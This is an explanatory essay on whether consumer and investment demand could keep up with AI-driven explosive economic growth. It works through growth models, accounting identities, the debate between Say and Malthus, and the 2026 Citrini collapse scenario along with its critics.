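# Can Demand Absorb Explosive AI Output?

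## The claim, and the economics needed to judge it

Most predictions of very fast economic growth from artificial intelligence (AI) start from production. If software and robots could do nearly all the work people do now, companies could add workers as fast as they could build machines, and output could grow many times faster than it does today. A smaller group of economists and commentators asks who would buy the extra output. Some of them think weak demand would hold growth well below what the technology allows, and a few think it could make the economy shrink. Their opponents reply that prices would fall until goods sold, that investment would take up what consumers did not buy, and that people would find new things to want.

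Several well-known people pressed the question in the second half of 2026. Robert Reich, the former US labour secretary, wrote in *Who’s Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026) that people in the AI industry had no answer when he asked them. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, complained in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that economic studies of AI look almost entirely at productivity and seldom ask what the extra productivity is for. *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer cousin_it on the forum LessWrong, called the question a fallacy because AI companies could buy from one another.

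### Income, payment and discovery

Before output shows up as growth, buyers need money, they have to find the product, and their use of it has to produce revenue for somebody. People who worry about demand often mean only one of these requirements, and a remedy for one, such as a cash payment to every household, may do nothing for the others.

Reich is concerned with income. Most households live mainly on wages, and *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) argues that AI's gains reach buyers through labour income, which AI itself displaces. How much this matters depends on two quantities. The *labour share* is the part of national income that workers receive. If the people of a town earn $100 million and $60 million of that is wages, the town's labour share is 60%. The *propensity to consume* is the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. A cleaner who gets a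 $100 bonus and spends $90 of it has a propensity to consume of 0.9. A rich investor who spends $20 of an extra $100 has one of 0.2. If $100 of income moves from the cleaner to the investor, shops lose $70 of sales, unless somebody borrows the investor's savings and spends them.

Payment can fail even when buyers have plenty of money. Someone who once paid a lawyer $300 to check a lease may now ask a chatbot that costs $20 a month. She gets much the same help, and the seller gets a fraction of the old revenue. Economists can already measure a gap of this type between quantity and money. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, which is at least a 21-fold rise each year. Spending on the computing behind it grew by a little over 140% a year, or about 2.4-fold. On those figures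 the computing cost of a unit of AI output fell by nearly nine tenths annually. (This is what companies spent on computing, including research and training, so it is only a rough guide to what customers paid.)

Whether a price cut raises or lowers a seller's revenue depends on the *price elasticity*, the percentage change in the quantity bought for a 1% change in price. Suppose a cinema that sells 100 tickets at $10 cuts the price to $9. If it sells 120 tickets, the elasticity is 2 and revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,080. If it sells only 105, the elasticity is 0.5 and revenue falls to $945. A price cut raises revenue when the elasticity is above one and lowers it when the elasticity is below one.

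*Discovery* is the process by which a buyer finds a product and judges it worth having. A reader with money and a free evening might love a particular new novel, but if thousands came out this year and nobody she knows has mentioned it, she won't buy it. Lack of time makes discovery harder, and it also limits demand directly. *AI需求瓶颈的解决之道* (2026), a pseudonymous commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, separates the limit on buyers' time from the limit on their ability to pay. In its example of the time limit, a person who watches an hour of video a day might stretch to an hour and a half, however good AI-made films become. The commentary treats the time limit as the easier one to escape, because people can switch to better things without consuming more of them.

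*Satiation*, the point at which a buyer wants no more of a good however cheap it is, is a separate obstacle. A diner who has drunk enough water turns down another glass even when it's free. Better recommendations would sell the book to the novel reader, who would have bought it had she known about it, but they wouldn't sell the diner more water.

### Why output, income and spending come to the same total

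One objection is that every dollar a buyer spends is income for somebody, so an economy should always earn enough to buy what it makes.

The premise is right. A textbook from Macmillan illustrates it with a $5 smoothie. The buyer's money is divided into $1 for rent and equipment, $1 for fruit and juice, $1 for wages, $1 for taxes and $1 for profit, so spending and income both total $5. National statisticians apply the same logic to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis can calculate GDP by adding up spending, incomes, or the value that each industry adds. *BEA's Economic Accounts, Part 3* (2026) explains that all three methods should in principle give the same figure. In practice the data sources differ, so the agency adds a balancing line, the statistical discrepancy, to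 reconcile spending with income.

The equality holds partly because statisticians count a rise in a company's stock of unsold goods as investment by that company, under the rules in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2019). Suppose a workshop is a whole economy. It makes 100 chairs a month at $10 each, and the $1,000 goes out as $600 of wages and $400 of profit. Households buy 80 chairs and save the rest of their money. The other 20 chairs go into the storeroom and count as $200 of investment by the workshop. Total spending is $800 plus $200, so output, income and spending all equal $1,000.

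The next month, the owner sees the full storeroom and makes only 80 chairs. Output is now $800, income is $800, and if households still buy 80 chairs, spending is $800. The three totals still match, even though the workshop has the tools and workers to make 100 chairs. The accounting equality is true at every level of output, so we can't use it to predict which level an economy will reach. Whether the workshop recovers or cuts again depends on how much households spend out of their smaller income and whether anybody borrows their savings.

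*Aggregate demand* is total spending by households, firms, governments and foreigners on newly produced goods and services. In a seaside town, it would include residents' grocery bills, the baker's new oven, the council's road repairs and what visitors from abroad spend on hotels. *Potential output* is what an economy could produce with its workers and machines fully employed. For a restaurant with 50 seats and enough staff to serve them, it is 50 meals per sitting. A *demand shortfall* occurs when actual output is below potential because total spending is too low. If the restaurant serves only 30 meals because too few customers come, it has a demand shortfall of 20 meals. Lost meals would not count as a demand shortfall if the cause were a broken oven.

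The economist Alex Imas gives an extreme version in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and credits the idea to Tom Cunningham. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners of capital, and everyone lives on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 of each a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing, so demand is the owners' 200 items a day, while the machines could supply 10,000. Output, income and spending are equal on the island too, at 200. Much of the later argument is over the parable's assumptions that the owners never find a new want, and that nobody gives the workers anything or hires them for some other task.

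### How saving can become spending

In the workshop and on the island, trouble begins when people with income do not spend it. Normally, banks and financial markets lend much of that money to firms that build things. The *investment share* is the part of output that goes into machines, data centres and other capital rather than consumption. A farmer who harvests 100 sacks of grain, eats 80 and plants 20 has an investment share of 20%. If consumers bought a smaller part of an automated economy's output, a higher investment share could fill the gap and keep the economy at its potential.

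*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, raises a difficulty with relying on this. Large-scale automation would itself push up the investment share, which might leave a consumer market too small to reward AI developers for innovating.

Interest rates usually match saving with investment. Borrowers care about the *real interest rate*, which is the interest rate minus inflation. If the interest rate is 5% and prices rise 3%, the real rate is 2%. When spending is weak, a central bank cuts its rate to make borrowing cheaper. Firms and households then take on projects that were not worthwhile before. Cuts stop working when rates are near zero, a limit that economists call the *zero lower bound*. If a bank charged customers 3% a year to hold their deposits, many would withdraw cash and keep it in a safe. At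 this limit, a central bank can still try other measures, but it can no longer raise spending by cutting its rate.

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model AI as raising potential output and lowering the workers' share of income. Because workers spend most of what they earn, aggregate demand may drop and a slump may follow, though looser monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom.

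### What growth of 30% a year means

*Explosive growth* means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* traces that threshold to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy and to Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), which reviews the arguments for and against an AI-driven acceleration. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

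Compounding makes the difference larger than "ten times" suggests. At 30% a year, output doubles in a little over two and a half years; at 3.1%, doubling takes almost 23 years. A household on $50,000 whose income grew by 30% a year would earn about $690,000 after ten years; at 3.1% it would earn about $68,000. Understanding AI's *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth*, which is sceptical of such predictions, points out that a generation of 30% growth would make the world 1,000 times richer. That would take about 26 years. For demand to keep up, people, firms and governments would have to find uses for a thousand times as much output.

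An *economic singularity* is a path on which the growth rate itself keeps rising, in some models without limit in finite time. A savings account that pays a fixed 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years, which is explosive growth at a steady rate. Suppose instead that the bank keeps raising the rate, so that the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All the doublings then fit within four years, and the balance passes any given number before the four years are up. Mathematicians call growth that goes to infinity at a fixed date hyperbolic. Nobody expects a real economy to reach infinity. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which takes the possibility of explosive growth seriously, accepts that resource limits must bind eventually and asks whether they would bind soon enough to matter.

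### Shrinking, slower than explosive, or unmeasured

A blocked channel could lead to any of three outcomes, which writers often confuse. Suppose an economy produces 100 this year.

An economy that produces 100 this year might produce 95 next year. This happens in the 2026 collapse scenario from the research firm Citrini, in which AI destroys white-collar jobs and company margins until spending falls and financial instruments fail. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* criticises this scenario. For output to shrink, demand has to fall below its present level, not merely fail to keep up with new machines.

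Or it might produce 110 when its machines could have made 130. Demand has fallen short by 20, but the economy has still grown nearly three times as fast as the world economy did in 2025. Many doubts about explosive growth are of this milder type. According to Coyle, even the "extreme" case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has GDP growing by 15.4% a year, about half the explosive threshold.

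Growth can also stay below the threshold without any shortage of spending if a few hard tasks hold up the rest. Economists analyse this using the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily buyers or producers replace one thing with another when relative prices change. It is high for butter and margarine, because a baker can switch between them, and low for cars and tyres, because each car needs four tyres however cheap cars become. As cars get cheaper, a larger share of drivers' spending therefore goes to tyres. When the elasticity is below one, economists call the two things complements. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that a desktop computer today gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because other steps in the work did not speed up to match.

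The remaining possibility is that measured output rises from 100 to 102 while people become better off by much more than 2%. Statisticians leave housework and care of one's own family out of GDP. A household that pays a cleaner $50 a week adds $2,600 a year to GDP. If it buys a cleaning robot instead, GDP includes the price of the robot once but not the cleaning it does afterwards. Falling prices alone need not cause this gap, since real GDP adjusts for price changes. But that adjustment is only as accurate as statisticians' measurements of the price and quality of what people use.

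According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP data can also overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting huge capital outlays, while understating its wider effects on productivity. Imas also distinguishes welfare from GDP because output could keep rising while the people who lost their wages became much poorer.

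## Growth models that produce an explosion, and who buys the output in them

Economists who study long-run growth ask how fast an economy's capacity to produce can rise. Their models start from a production function, a formula for how much output a given stock of machines, workers and technology yields. To get from 3% growth to 30%, they change what machines can do in that formula, and they seldom have to change their assumptions about buyers.

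### When machines do the workers' jobs

If a haulage firm has ten lorries and ten drivers, an eleventh lorry adds little because nobody is free to drive it. Whole economies work in much the same way, because machines and workers are complements today and companies can build machines but not people. Rich countries have therefore had to keep raising labour productivity, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the pace since the Industrial Revolution at about 2% a year.

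If lorries drive themselves, an eleventh lorry is as useful as the tenth. Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case as Y = AK + BL, where Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivities. Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The economy can spend its output on machines, which produce more output, and a shortage of workers doesn't slow this down. If A stays the same, output grows at a steady rate, which may be very high. If engineers keep improving the machines, both A and the growth rate rise.

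The labour share shrinks along the way. Suppose machines contribute 40 of an economy's 100 units of output and workers contribute 60. When the machines' part has grown tenfold, output is 460 and the workers' 60 is only 13% of it, though they are no poorer than before. The effect on wages in general is less clear. Wages can rise quickly if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, and they can fall if land or some other resource is scarce.

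Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out what it would take for such an economy to grow 30% a year, even without technological progress. They treat AI systems as digital workers that companies can buy, and they split investment between these and ordinary capital. Growth passes 30% if one digital worker costs no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They put the cost at about $15,000 by multiplying an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs by the price of AI chips. At that cost, growth would reach 30% if the economy saved at least 20% of its output, roughly what Western countries have saved historically.

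That result depends heavily on the price of a digital worker. At $50,000, the required saving rate would be about 46%, and at $150,000 the economy would have to invest everything it made. The $15,000 figure is also based on the assumption that AI software becomes as efficient as the brain. Delays of a few years between paying for the digital workers and using them only slightly lower the growth rate that Erdil and Besiroglu find.

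Land and minerals could limit growth, because nobody can manufacture more of them. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%. In their model with scarce land, the growth rate settles at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the economy cannot accumulate. Today the main such input is labour, which receives about two thirds of income, so 1% technological progress gives about 1.5% growth. If machines replaced labour and only land's 5% remained, the same 1% would give 20% growth.

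### When machines do the research

Any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a lorry, so a better battery design helps every factory. In the standard account, technology improves faster when more people do research, but new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The outcome depends on the balance between these two forces, which economists express as the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. Most of these writers start from a figure of about one third, which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy.

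Suppose AI does all the research, people still do the production, and each 1% increase in research computers eventually improves technology by a third of a percent. If technology improves by 10%, output rises by about 10%, which pays for 10% more research computers. These eventually improve technology by another 3.3%, which pays for 3.3% more computers, which add 1.1%, and so on. The gains total about 15%. This is why Trammell and Korinek doubt that automating research alone would produce explosive growth. With the same one-third figure, they find that it would raise long-run growth in output per person from a third of the rate of population growth to half of it.

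The feedback would become explosive if the figure were above one, and it may be in some fields. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it is about five for semiconductors, if that industry borrowed nothing from research elsewhere, and more than one for AI software. Companies could also run many copies of their best AI researcher, whereas human research teams have to hire less able people as they expand. But some knowledge comes only from making and using things, so a million brilliant virtual researchers might have to wait for factories to generate data. Trammell and Korinek report that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek generalise the condition for an explosion to a model in which better chips and better software both add virtual researchers.

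Even a temporary burst could be large. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers if AI software matched the brain's efficiency. The world has about that many human researchers now.

The two mechanisms are stronger together. Suppose machines have replaced people throughout the economy, but other limits mean that 1% more machines directly yields only 0.7% more output. Part of that extra output goes into research, which adds roughly another 0.32% at Bloom's figure of 0.32. The total is 1.02%, so each 1% increase in machines produces enough extra output to add slightly more than 1% again, and growth keeps accelerating. By this reasoning, Erdil and Besiroglu find runaway growth whenever the direct return to machines is above 0.68, even if it is below 1. Trammell and Korinek's condition for the same case is equivalent.

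Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If AI automates all production and technology keeps improving, growth rates rise without limit, but output is finite on any date. If AI also automates the search for ideas, output can become infinite by a fixed date, provided ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.

### Who buys the output

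In all of these models, the production function determines output, and the modeller then divides it among uses. Aghion and colleagues write Y = C + I, so all output is either consumed or invested. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) adds research as a third use. Whatever households don't consume becomes machines or research, without a bank having to find a borrower. If the workshop from the previous section worked this way, its 20 unsold chairs would immediately become tools, and the owner would have no reason to cut production.

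A demand shortfall therefore cannot happen in these models. Economists leave it out on purpose because they are studying potential output, and that choice is sensible for many questions. But it means the models are not evidence that spending would keep up with output.

They are more useful for working out how much investment an explosion would need. If technology and the ratio of capital to output hold steady, then:

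growth = investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Depreciation is the fraction of the capital stock that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti use an investment share of 20%, capital worth 2.5 years of output and depreciation of 5%. One unit of capital then yields 0.4 units of output a year, and growth is 20% × 0.4 − 5% = 3%, which is about right for the recent past. For growth of 30%, with the same depreciation, the investment share would have to be much larger unless capital became more productive:

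| Capital stock, in years of output | Investment share needed for 30% growth | Share left for consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 105% | impossible |
| 2.5 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.67 | 23% | 77% |

With capital worth three years of output, the economy couldn't grow 30% a year even if nobody consumed anything, since investing all output gives growth of about 28%. An explosion therefore needs machines that produce far more per dollar than today's, such as Erdil and Besiroglu's cheap digital workers. Growth of 30% from a saving rate of 20% implies capital worth only about two thirds of a year's output. Steady technological progress would also help. If it added 10 percentage points to growth every year, the required saving rate would drop from the impossible 105% in the first row to 75%, which is still far above normal.

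In the row with capital worth 1.5 years of output, consumers get 47.5 of every 100 units of output, and the rest is invested. If they got 80 before the switch, they would be worse off for only about two years, because consumption also grows by 30% a year. By the tenth year it would be about 655. A high investment share reduces how much consumers have to absorb at any one time, but that amount still has to grow as fast as output.

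Consumption could grow more slowly than output only if the investment share kept rising, which makes growth faster in the formula. If households in the 1.5-year economy lost interest in buying more and investment rose towards 100% of output, growth would climb from 30% towards 62%, with nearly all output going into machines that build more machines.

This result depends on investment continuing regardless of what people want. When households choose how much to save, they compare the return on a machine with the value of consuming now. In the usual models, consumption growth equals the rate of return minus the household's impatience, all divided by η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a return of 32% and impatience of 2%, households plan for consumption growth of 30% if η is 1, 15% if it is 2, and 3% if it is 10. When η is high, people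 expect to gain little from being richer, so they consume more of their income now and the machines multiply more slowly.

Trammell and Korinek prove that for any fixed η, saving cannot fall quickly enough to prevent an explosion when machines keep improving, because the return on them keeps rising too. The one exception they mention is an η that rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people get richer, which is one way to model satiation. So a limit on human wants could stop an explosion by removing the reason to invest, even in a model without a demand shortfall.

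They also consider an economy in which machines can make machines without human help but consumer goods still need workers. Suppose a 1% increase in machines raises the output of consumer goods by 0.4%. If the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 12%. If consumer goods depend more strictly on workers, consumption grows no faster than workers' productivity. GDP includes newly built machines, so it could grow much faster than consumption. Purchases of machines by machine-makers can sustain GDP growth for some time, but investors who buy machines to build more machines still expect that someone will eventually want the final output.

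### Epoch's GATE model

The research group Epoch AI combined these mechanisms in GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which anyone can run online with their own assumptions. In the model, investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and software. This gives AI more computing power, so it can perform a larger share of the tasks that people do for a living. Output rises, and the economy invests part of it in more AI.

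With its standard settings, GATE gives world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho (2025) call "far too aggressive to be plausible" in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They built the model to study broad patterns, not to make precise predictions. They were surprised by how early growth took off. It can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks.

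GATE also puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project was a $500 billion commitment. The optimal figure is so high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all of their work would justify a large upfront investment.

Epoch added three optional features to moderate the model's results. The first reduces the return that AI developers expect from research, since competitors copy much of it. The second makes investors uncertain about how much AI will be able to automate. In Potlogea and Ho's cautious run, investors face a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks. The third stops workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over their own. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full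 automation. The first two features together cut the initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, mostly because of the uncertainty.

Potlogea and Ho say they do not fully understand why real companies invest so much less than this. They suggest fear of regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and conformism. Investors would also hold back if they doubted that customers would pay for the output, but Potlogea and Ho do not discuss this. None of the three features deals with buyers.

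As it stands, GATE could not easily include a shortfall in demand. In *GATE* (2025), a benevolent planner chooses all saving and investment to give one representative household the best possible consumption over time. The household gets both the wages and the profits, so spending does not change when AI moves income from workers to owners. The planner also never builds a factory whose output nobody will use. The paper acknowledges its "relatively simple specification of demand", which leaves out differences in people's tastes and changes in what they buy as they get richer. It defends the planner as a way to describe what an economy could produce, and as a reasonable forecast if the main markets are competitive.

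In GATE, companies that expand quickly do pay more for each machine, because suppliers and builders are busy. If we set the strength of this effect at one year (GATE's formula measures it in time), expanding the capital stock by 35% in a year costs 17.5% extra. In the 1.5-year economy above, the investment share needed for 30% growth would then rise from 52.5% to about 62%.

### Tasks that stay hard to automate

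Most economists who doubt the explosion base their argument on limits to production. Suppose AI reads a hospital's scans instantly and for free, but patients still need surgeons. The hospital can treat more patients only if it has more surgeons or they work faster. Aghion and colleagues model a whole economy this way. In their model, growth depends on the essential tasks that improve slowest, while cheap, automated goods take up a falling share of spending.

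The same can happen in research. Even if an AI overcomes the limits of human memory, the remaining discoveries may be rare. They compare research to fishing, where AI may help the fishermen but does not change what is in the pond.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that output would rise by only about 18% if AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity, because the other two thirds would limit the gain. That third is roughly all the jobs people do at a computer. The calculation keeps the amount of other work fixed, so it leaves out any gain from office workers moving into that work. The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

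Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time under two sets of assumptions. If machines keep improving relative to workers at the average historical pace for private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. So they do not rule out an explosion and mainly dispute its speed. They admit that their evidence is weak in one place, because they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks industries had automated in the past, a step they call heroic. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the advantage of machines over workers in the private business data could be almost nothing.

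This objection is about supply, though it resembles one about demand because in both cases AI gets much cheaper and the economy does not grow to match. A hospital that is short of surgeons has a queue of patients and rising surgeons' fees, while a hospital whose patients have lost their incomes has surgeons with nothing to do. Sending every household a cheque would help the second hospital, but at the first it would mostly make operations more expensive.

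The two objections are also hard to combine at full strength about the same economy. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if a few essential tasks always need people, machine owners' share of income eventually falls to zero, and workers earn nearly everything. Those workers would have plenty to spend. If AI does every task, the owners end up with all the income, and the question of who will buy the output becomes serious, but no bottleneck is left to slow production.

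Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's conjecture that people may keep paying for human childcare, sport, art and religious services even after machines can provide them. This preference would act like a production bottleneck because the supply of humans is limited. How much it would slow growth depends on how much of their income people want to spend on human-provided services.

### Hammond's critique

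Samuel Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation argues against Erdil and Besiroglu, raising objections about both production and buyers. He expects AI to speed growth up a lot, but he struggles to imagine 30% a year for any sustained period.

Hammond first objects to the threshold of 0.68, which holds only if the return to research stays at 0.32 while the number of AI researchers multiplies. He would expect the return to drift towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. This objection is fair, because Bloom's estimate comes from an economy in which research effort grew by a few per cent a year, and nobody has seen what happens when it grows a hundredfold. But Trammell and Korinek's calculation with scarce land gives very fast growth without any explosion in ideas, as long as technology keeps improving a little.

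Hammond then doubts that a company's gains from size carry over to the whole economy. His example is a pizzeria that gets more productive as it grows. Eventually its customers tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, and the hamburger business has to start learning from the beginning because knowing how to make pizza does not help much. Growth models with one all-purpose good leave out both the limit on demand for any one product and the limit on supply when skills transfer poorly.

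Hammond's third objection is that a growth model needs humans as the final consumers even if AI can do every job. If the owners of capital spent all their income on building more capital, he argues, production would far outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would look like China's ghost cities. The saving rule above gave a similar answer, but Hammond reaches his through falling profits and wasted investment.

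But he draws no conclusion from it about long-run growth. He treats a shortage of spending as a short-run problem that central banks and governments can fix. In the long run he accepts Say's law, that supply creates its own demand, because producing something gives people the income to buy something else. This division between short run and long run is harder to maintain in an economy growing at 30% a year. Its capacity would almost quadruple in five years, so a shortfall that took policymakers five years to fix would last through a large part of the transformation.

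Hammond also thinks the saying that human wants are infinite is a fiction, because people have only so many hours and so much capacity to take things in. The comedian Jay Leno owns many cars but can drive only one at a time, and Hammond regards the rest as something like savings. A shortage of hours acts like the shortage of surgeons, except that the scarce input is the buyer's own time.

Hammond also imagines people who upload their minds and live in a virtual world, where anyone can have a thousand cars for the price of the electricity. Production of actual cars would collapse, and GDP would fall even though people had everything they wanted.

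## The 2026 collapse scenario and the reply that prices adjust

Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century about whether a whole economy can produce too much. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued in his *Treatise on Political Economy* (1803) that it cannot, because people ultimately pay for products with other products. A baker sells bread because she wants shoes, and money only carries the value between the two trades. If shoes pile up unsold, cobblers have made too many shoes, or other people have made too little to offer in exchange. Producers can make the wrong mix of goods, but not too much of everything. This is Say's law, which Hammond accepts for the long run.

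In *Principles of Political Economy* (1820), published during the slump that followed the Napoleonic Wars, Thomas Malthus argued that a "general glut" was possible. He reasoned that employers would hire workers only if the product sold for more than their wages, so workers could not buy everything they made and somebody else had to buy the rest. Factory owners preferred to save and build more factories, so Malthus looked to landlords, who spent their rents on servants and luxuries. David Ricardo sided with Say and replied that saving is a type of spending, since a saver's money pays for machines and the people who build them.

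Ricardo's answer works if savers lend or invest promptly. If the baker keeps her earnings in a drawer because she expects cheaper shoes next year, the cobbler loses a sale and no other purchase replaces it.

Malthus was writing during what the economic historian Robert Allen calls the Engels' pause. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes it as a time when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. So stagnant wages do not always stop growth. But British growth was slow by modern standards, and factory owners never had to find buyers for 30% more goods every year.

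The software entrepreneur Martin Ford revived the worry in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). He pictured the mass market as a tunnel full of moving lights, where each light is a consumer and shines more brightly the more that person can spend. A company that automates dims only a few lights and hardly notices, because its own workers are a tiny part of its market, but when every company automates, the tunnel goes dark because consumers can no longer buy what the companies sell.

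Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, was more concerned with unpaid contributions. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) he compared Kodak, which employed about 140,000 people at its height, with Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Instagram's users supplied the photographs that made it valuable, and nobody paid them. Lanier thought the paid economy would shrink as software took over more of it, unless companies paid people for their data.

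### Citrini's chain of events

On 22 February 2026, the research firm Citrini published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which adds dates and company names to this argument. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini calls it a scenario, not a prediction.

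In the scenario, the trouble begins in software. AI coding tools let companies rebuild in weeks the programs they used to rent, so software sellers have to cut their prices. Their customers are also laying off office workers. ServiceNow, a real company that charges per user, loses 15% of its licences when its clients cut 15% of their staff. It then lays off workers of its own and spends the savings on AI.

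Citrini gives the example of a firm that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI suppliers earn four times as much from it, but its combined spending on the two has fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Weak sales do not slow the AI boom in the scenario because companies in difficulty buy more AI to replace more expensive staff.

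In the scenario, people who lose their jobs spend less. One product manager goes from a $180,000 salary to $45,000 as an Uber driver, and others like her crowd into service work and push down wages there. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and automate to protect their margins, which causes more layoffs. AI agents also compare prices for people who never bothered to. Insurers lose the 15–20% of premiums they earned from customers who renewed without shopping around, and dozens of new delivery apps undercut DoorDash. The US is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

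Loans that financed buyouts of software companies then go bad. Lenders had assumed that subscription revenue would continue, and life insurers hold much of this debt. Markets crash in November 2027. By mid-2028 house prices in San Francisco are down 11%, and borrowers with excellent credit are struggling with mortgages they took out on salaries they no longer earn. Interest rate cuts ease the financial stress but do not bring back the product manager's job, which an AI agent now does for $200 a month. Citrini describes this as a feedback loop with no natural brake.

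The Dow Jones index fell by about 800 points on the Monday after Citrini published its memo. Krugman (2026), in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thinks the memo may have contributed, and compares it to Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion. The fall shows that investors were nervous, but it is not evidence that the scenario is right, because the memo presented no new facts.

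### Chen's formal version

In March 2026 Xupeng Chen, an engineer at New York University, turned the story into equations in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. His main equation describes how the labour share changes over time. In words:

change in labour share = new tasks for people − replacement by AI − extra replacement after disappointing sales

If AI takes over work worth 2% of national income in a year and people find new tasks worth 1.5%, the labour share falls by half a percentage point. If companies' sales are also 1% lower than expected, they automate more to protect their margins, which lowers the labour share by another 0.3 points under Chen's settings.

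There are three possible outcomes. The labour share holds up if new tasks appear at least as fast as AI takes over old ones. If they appear more slowly, but AI capability grows at less than a threshold rate, the labour share falls and then settles at a lower level. If capability grows faster than that, the loop keeps reinforcing itself and the labour share falls towards zero.

The threshold is unreliable. Chen's formula, with his own parameter values, gives about 44% growth in AI capability a year. Yet he describes 40% a year as explosive, and in his simulations the labour share collapses at only 20% if the government does nothing. The loop also needs companies to keep overestimating their sales. Chen defines the pressure on margins as the gap between expected and actual demand, so if managers learn to expect weak sales, the gap closes and the extra automation stops even though sales remain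 low.

"Ghost GDP" is Citrini's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Chen defines it more precisely as the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of total wages. If output grows by 5% and wages by 1%, Ghost GDP is 4 percentage points. He argues that when output grows faster than wages, money changes hands less often, because owners of capital spend less of their income than workers do. As evidence he cites a 36% fall since 1997 in the velocity of money, the number of times a year that the average dollar is spent on new output.

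His formula explains only a small part of that fall. The labour share has dropped by about 19% since 1960, to 56% of income, which would have lowered velocity by about 14%. The rest must have other causes, such as the huge amount of money that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, created after 2008.

Chen ran the model 2,000 times with different parameter values, an exercise he calls a stress test. In the typical run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but about 14% of runs produced a demand shortfall of more than 30%. That share depends on the range of values Chen chose to try, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

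He also models businesses that profit from their customers' lack of time or information. Suppose a travel site earns $10 on each booking, $3 for the service itself and $7 because travellers do not compare prices. As AI agents compare prices for them, the $7 shrinks towards zero and the $3 remains. Chen estimates that such frictions account for 60–80% of the margins of travel sites and sellers of software licences. For lawyers the share is 30–50%, and licensing rules protect them.

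### The broker's loss and the customer's saving

Chen's formula gives the revenue that the travel site loses, but the travellers keep that money. Neil Shearing of the consultancy Capital Economics makes this his main objection to Citrini in *On that AI "doom loop"* (2026), arguing that Citrini reasons from what happens to individual industries. When insurance brokers lose revenue, their spending power falls and their customers' rises.

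Suppose 1,000 households in a town each pay a broker $500 a year, and AI lets them get the same service for $100. The brokers lose $400,000 a year and the households save the same amount. If both groups spend 90% of their income, total spending does not change. The households might spend the money at a restaurant or on a summer camp. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, points out that this spending creates jobs too, though often in different parts of the economy from the jobs lost to AI.

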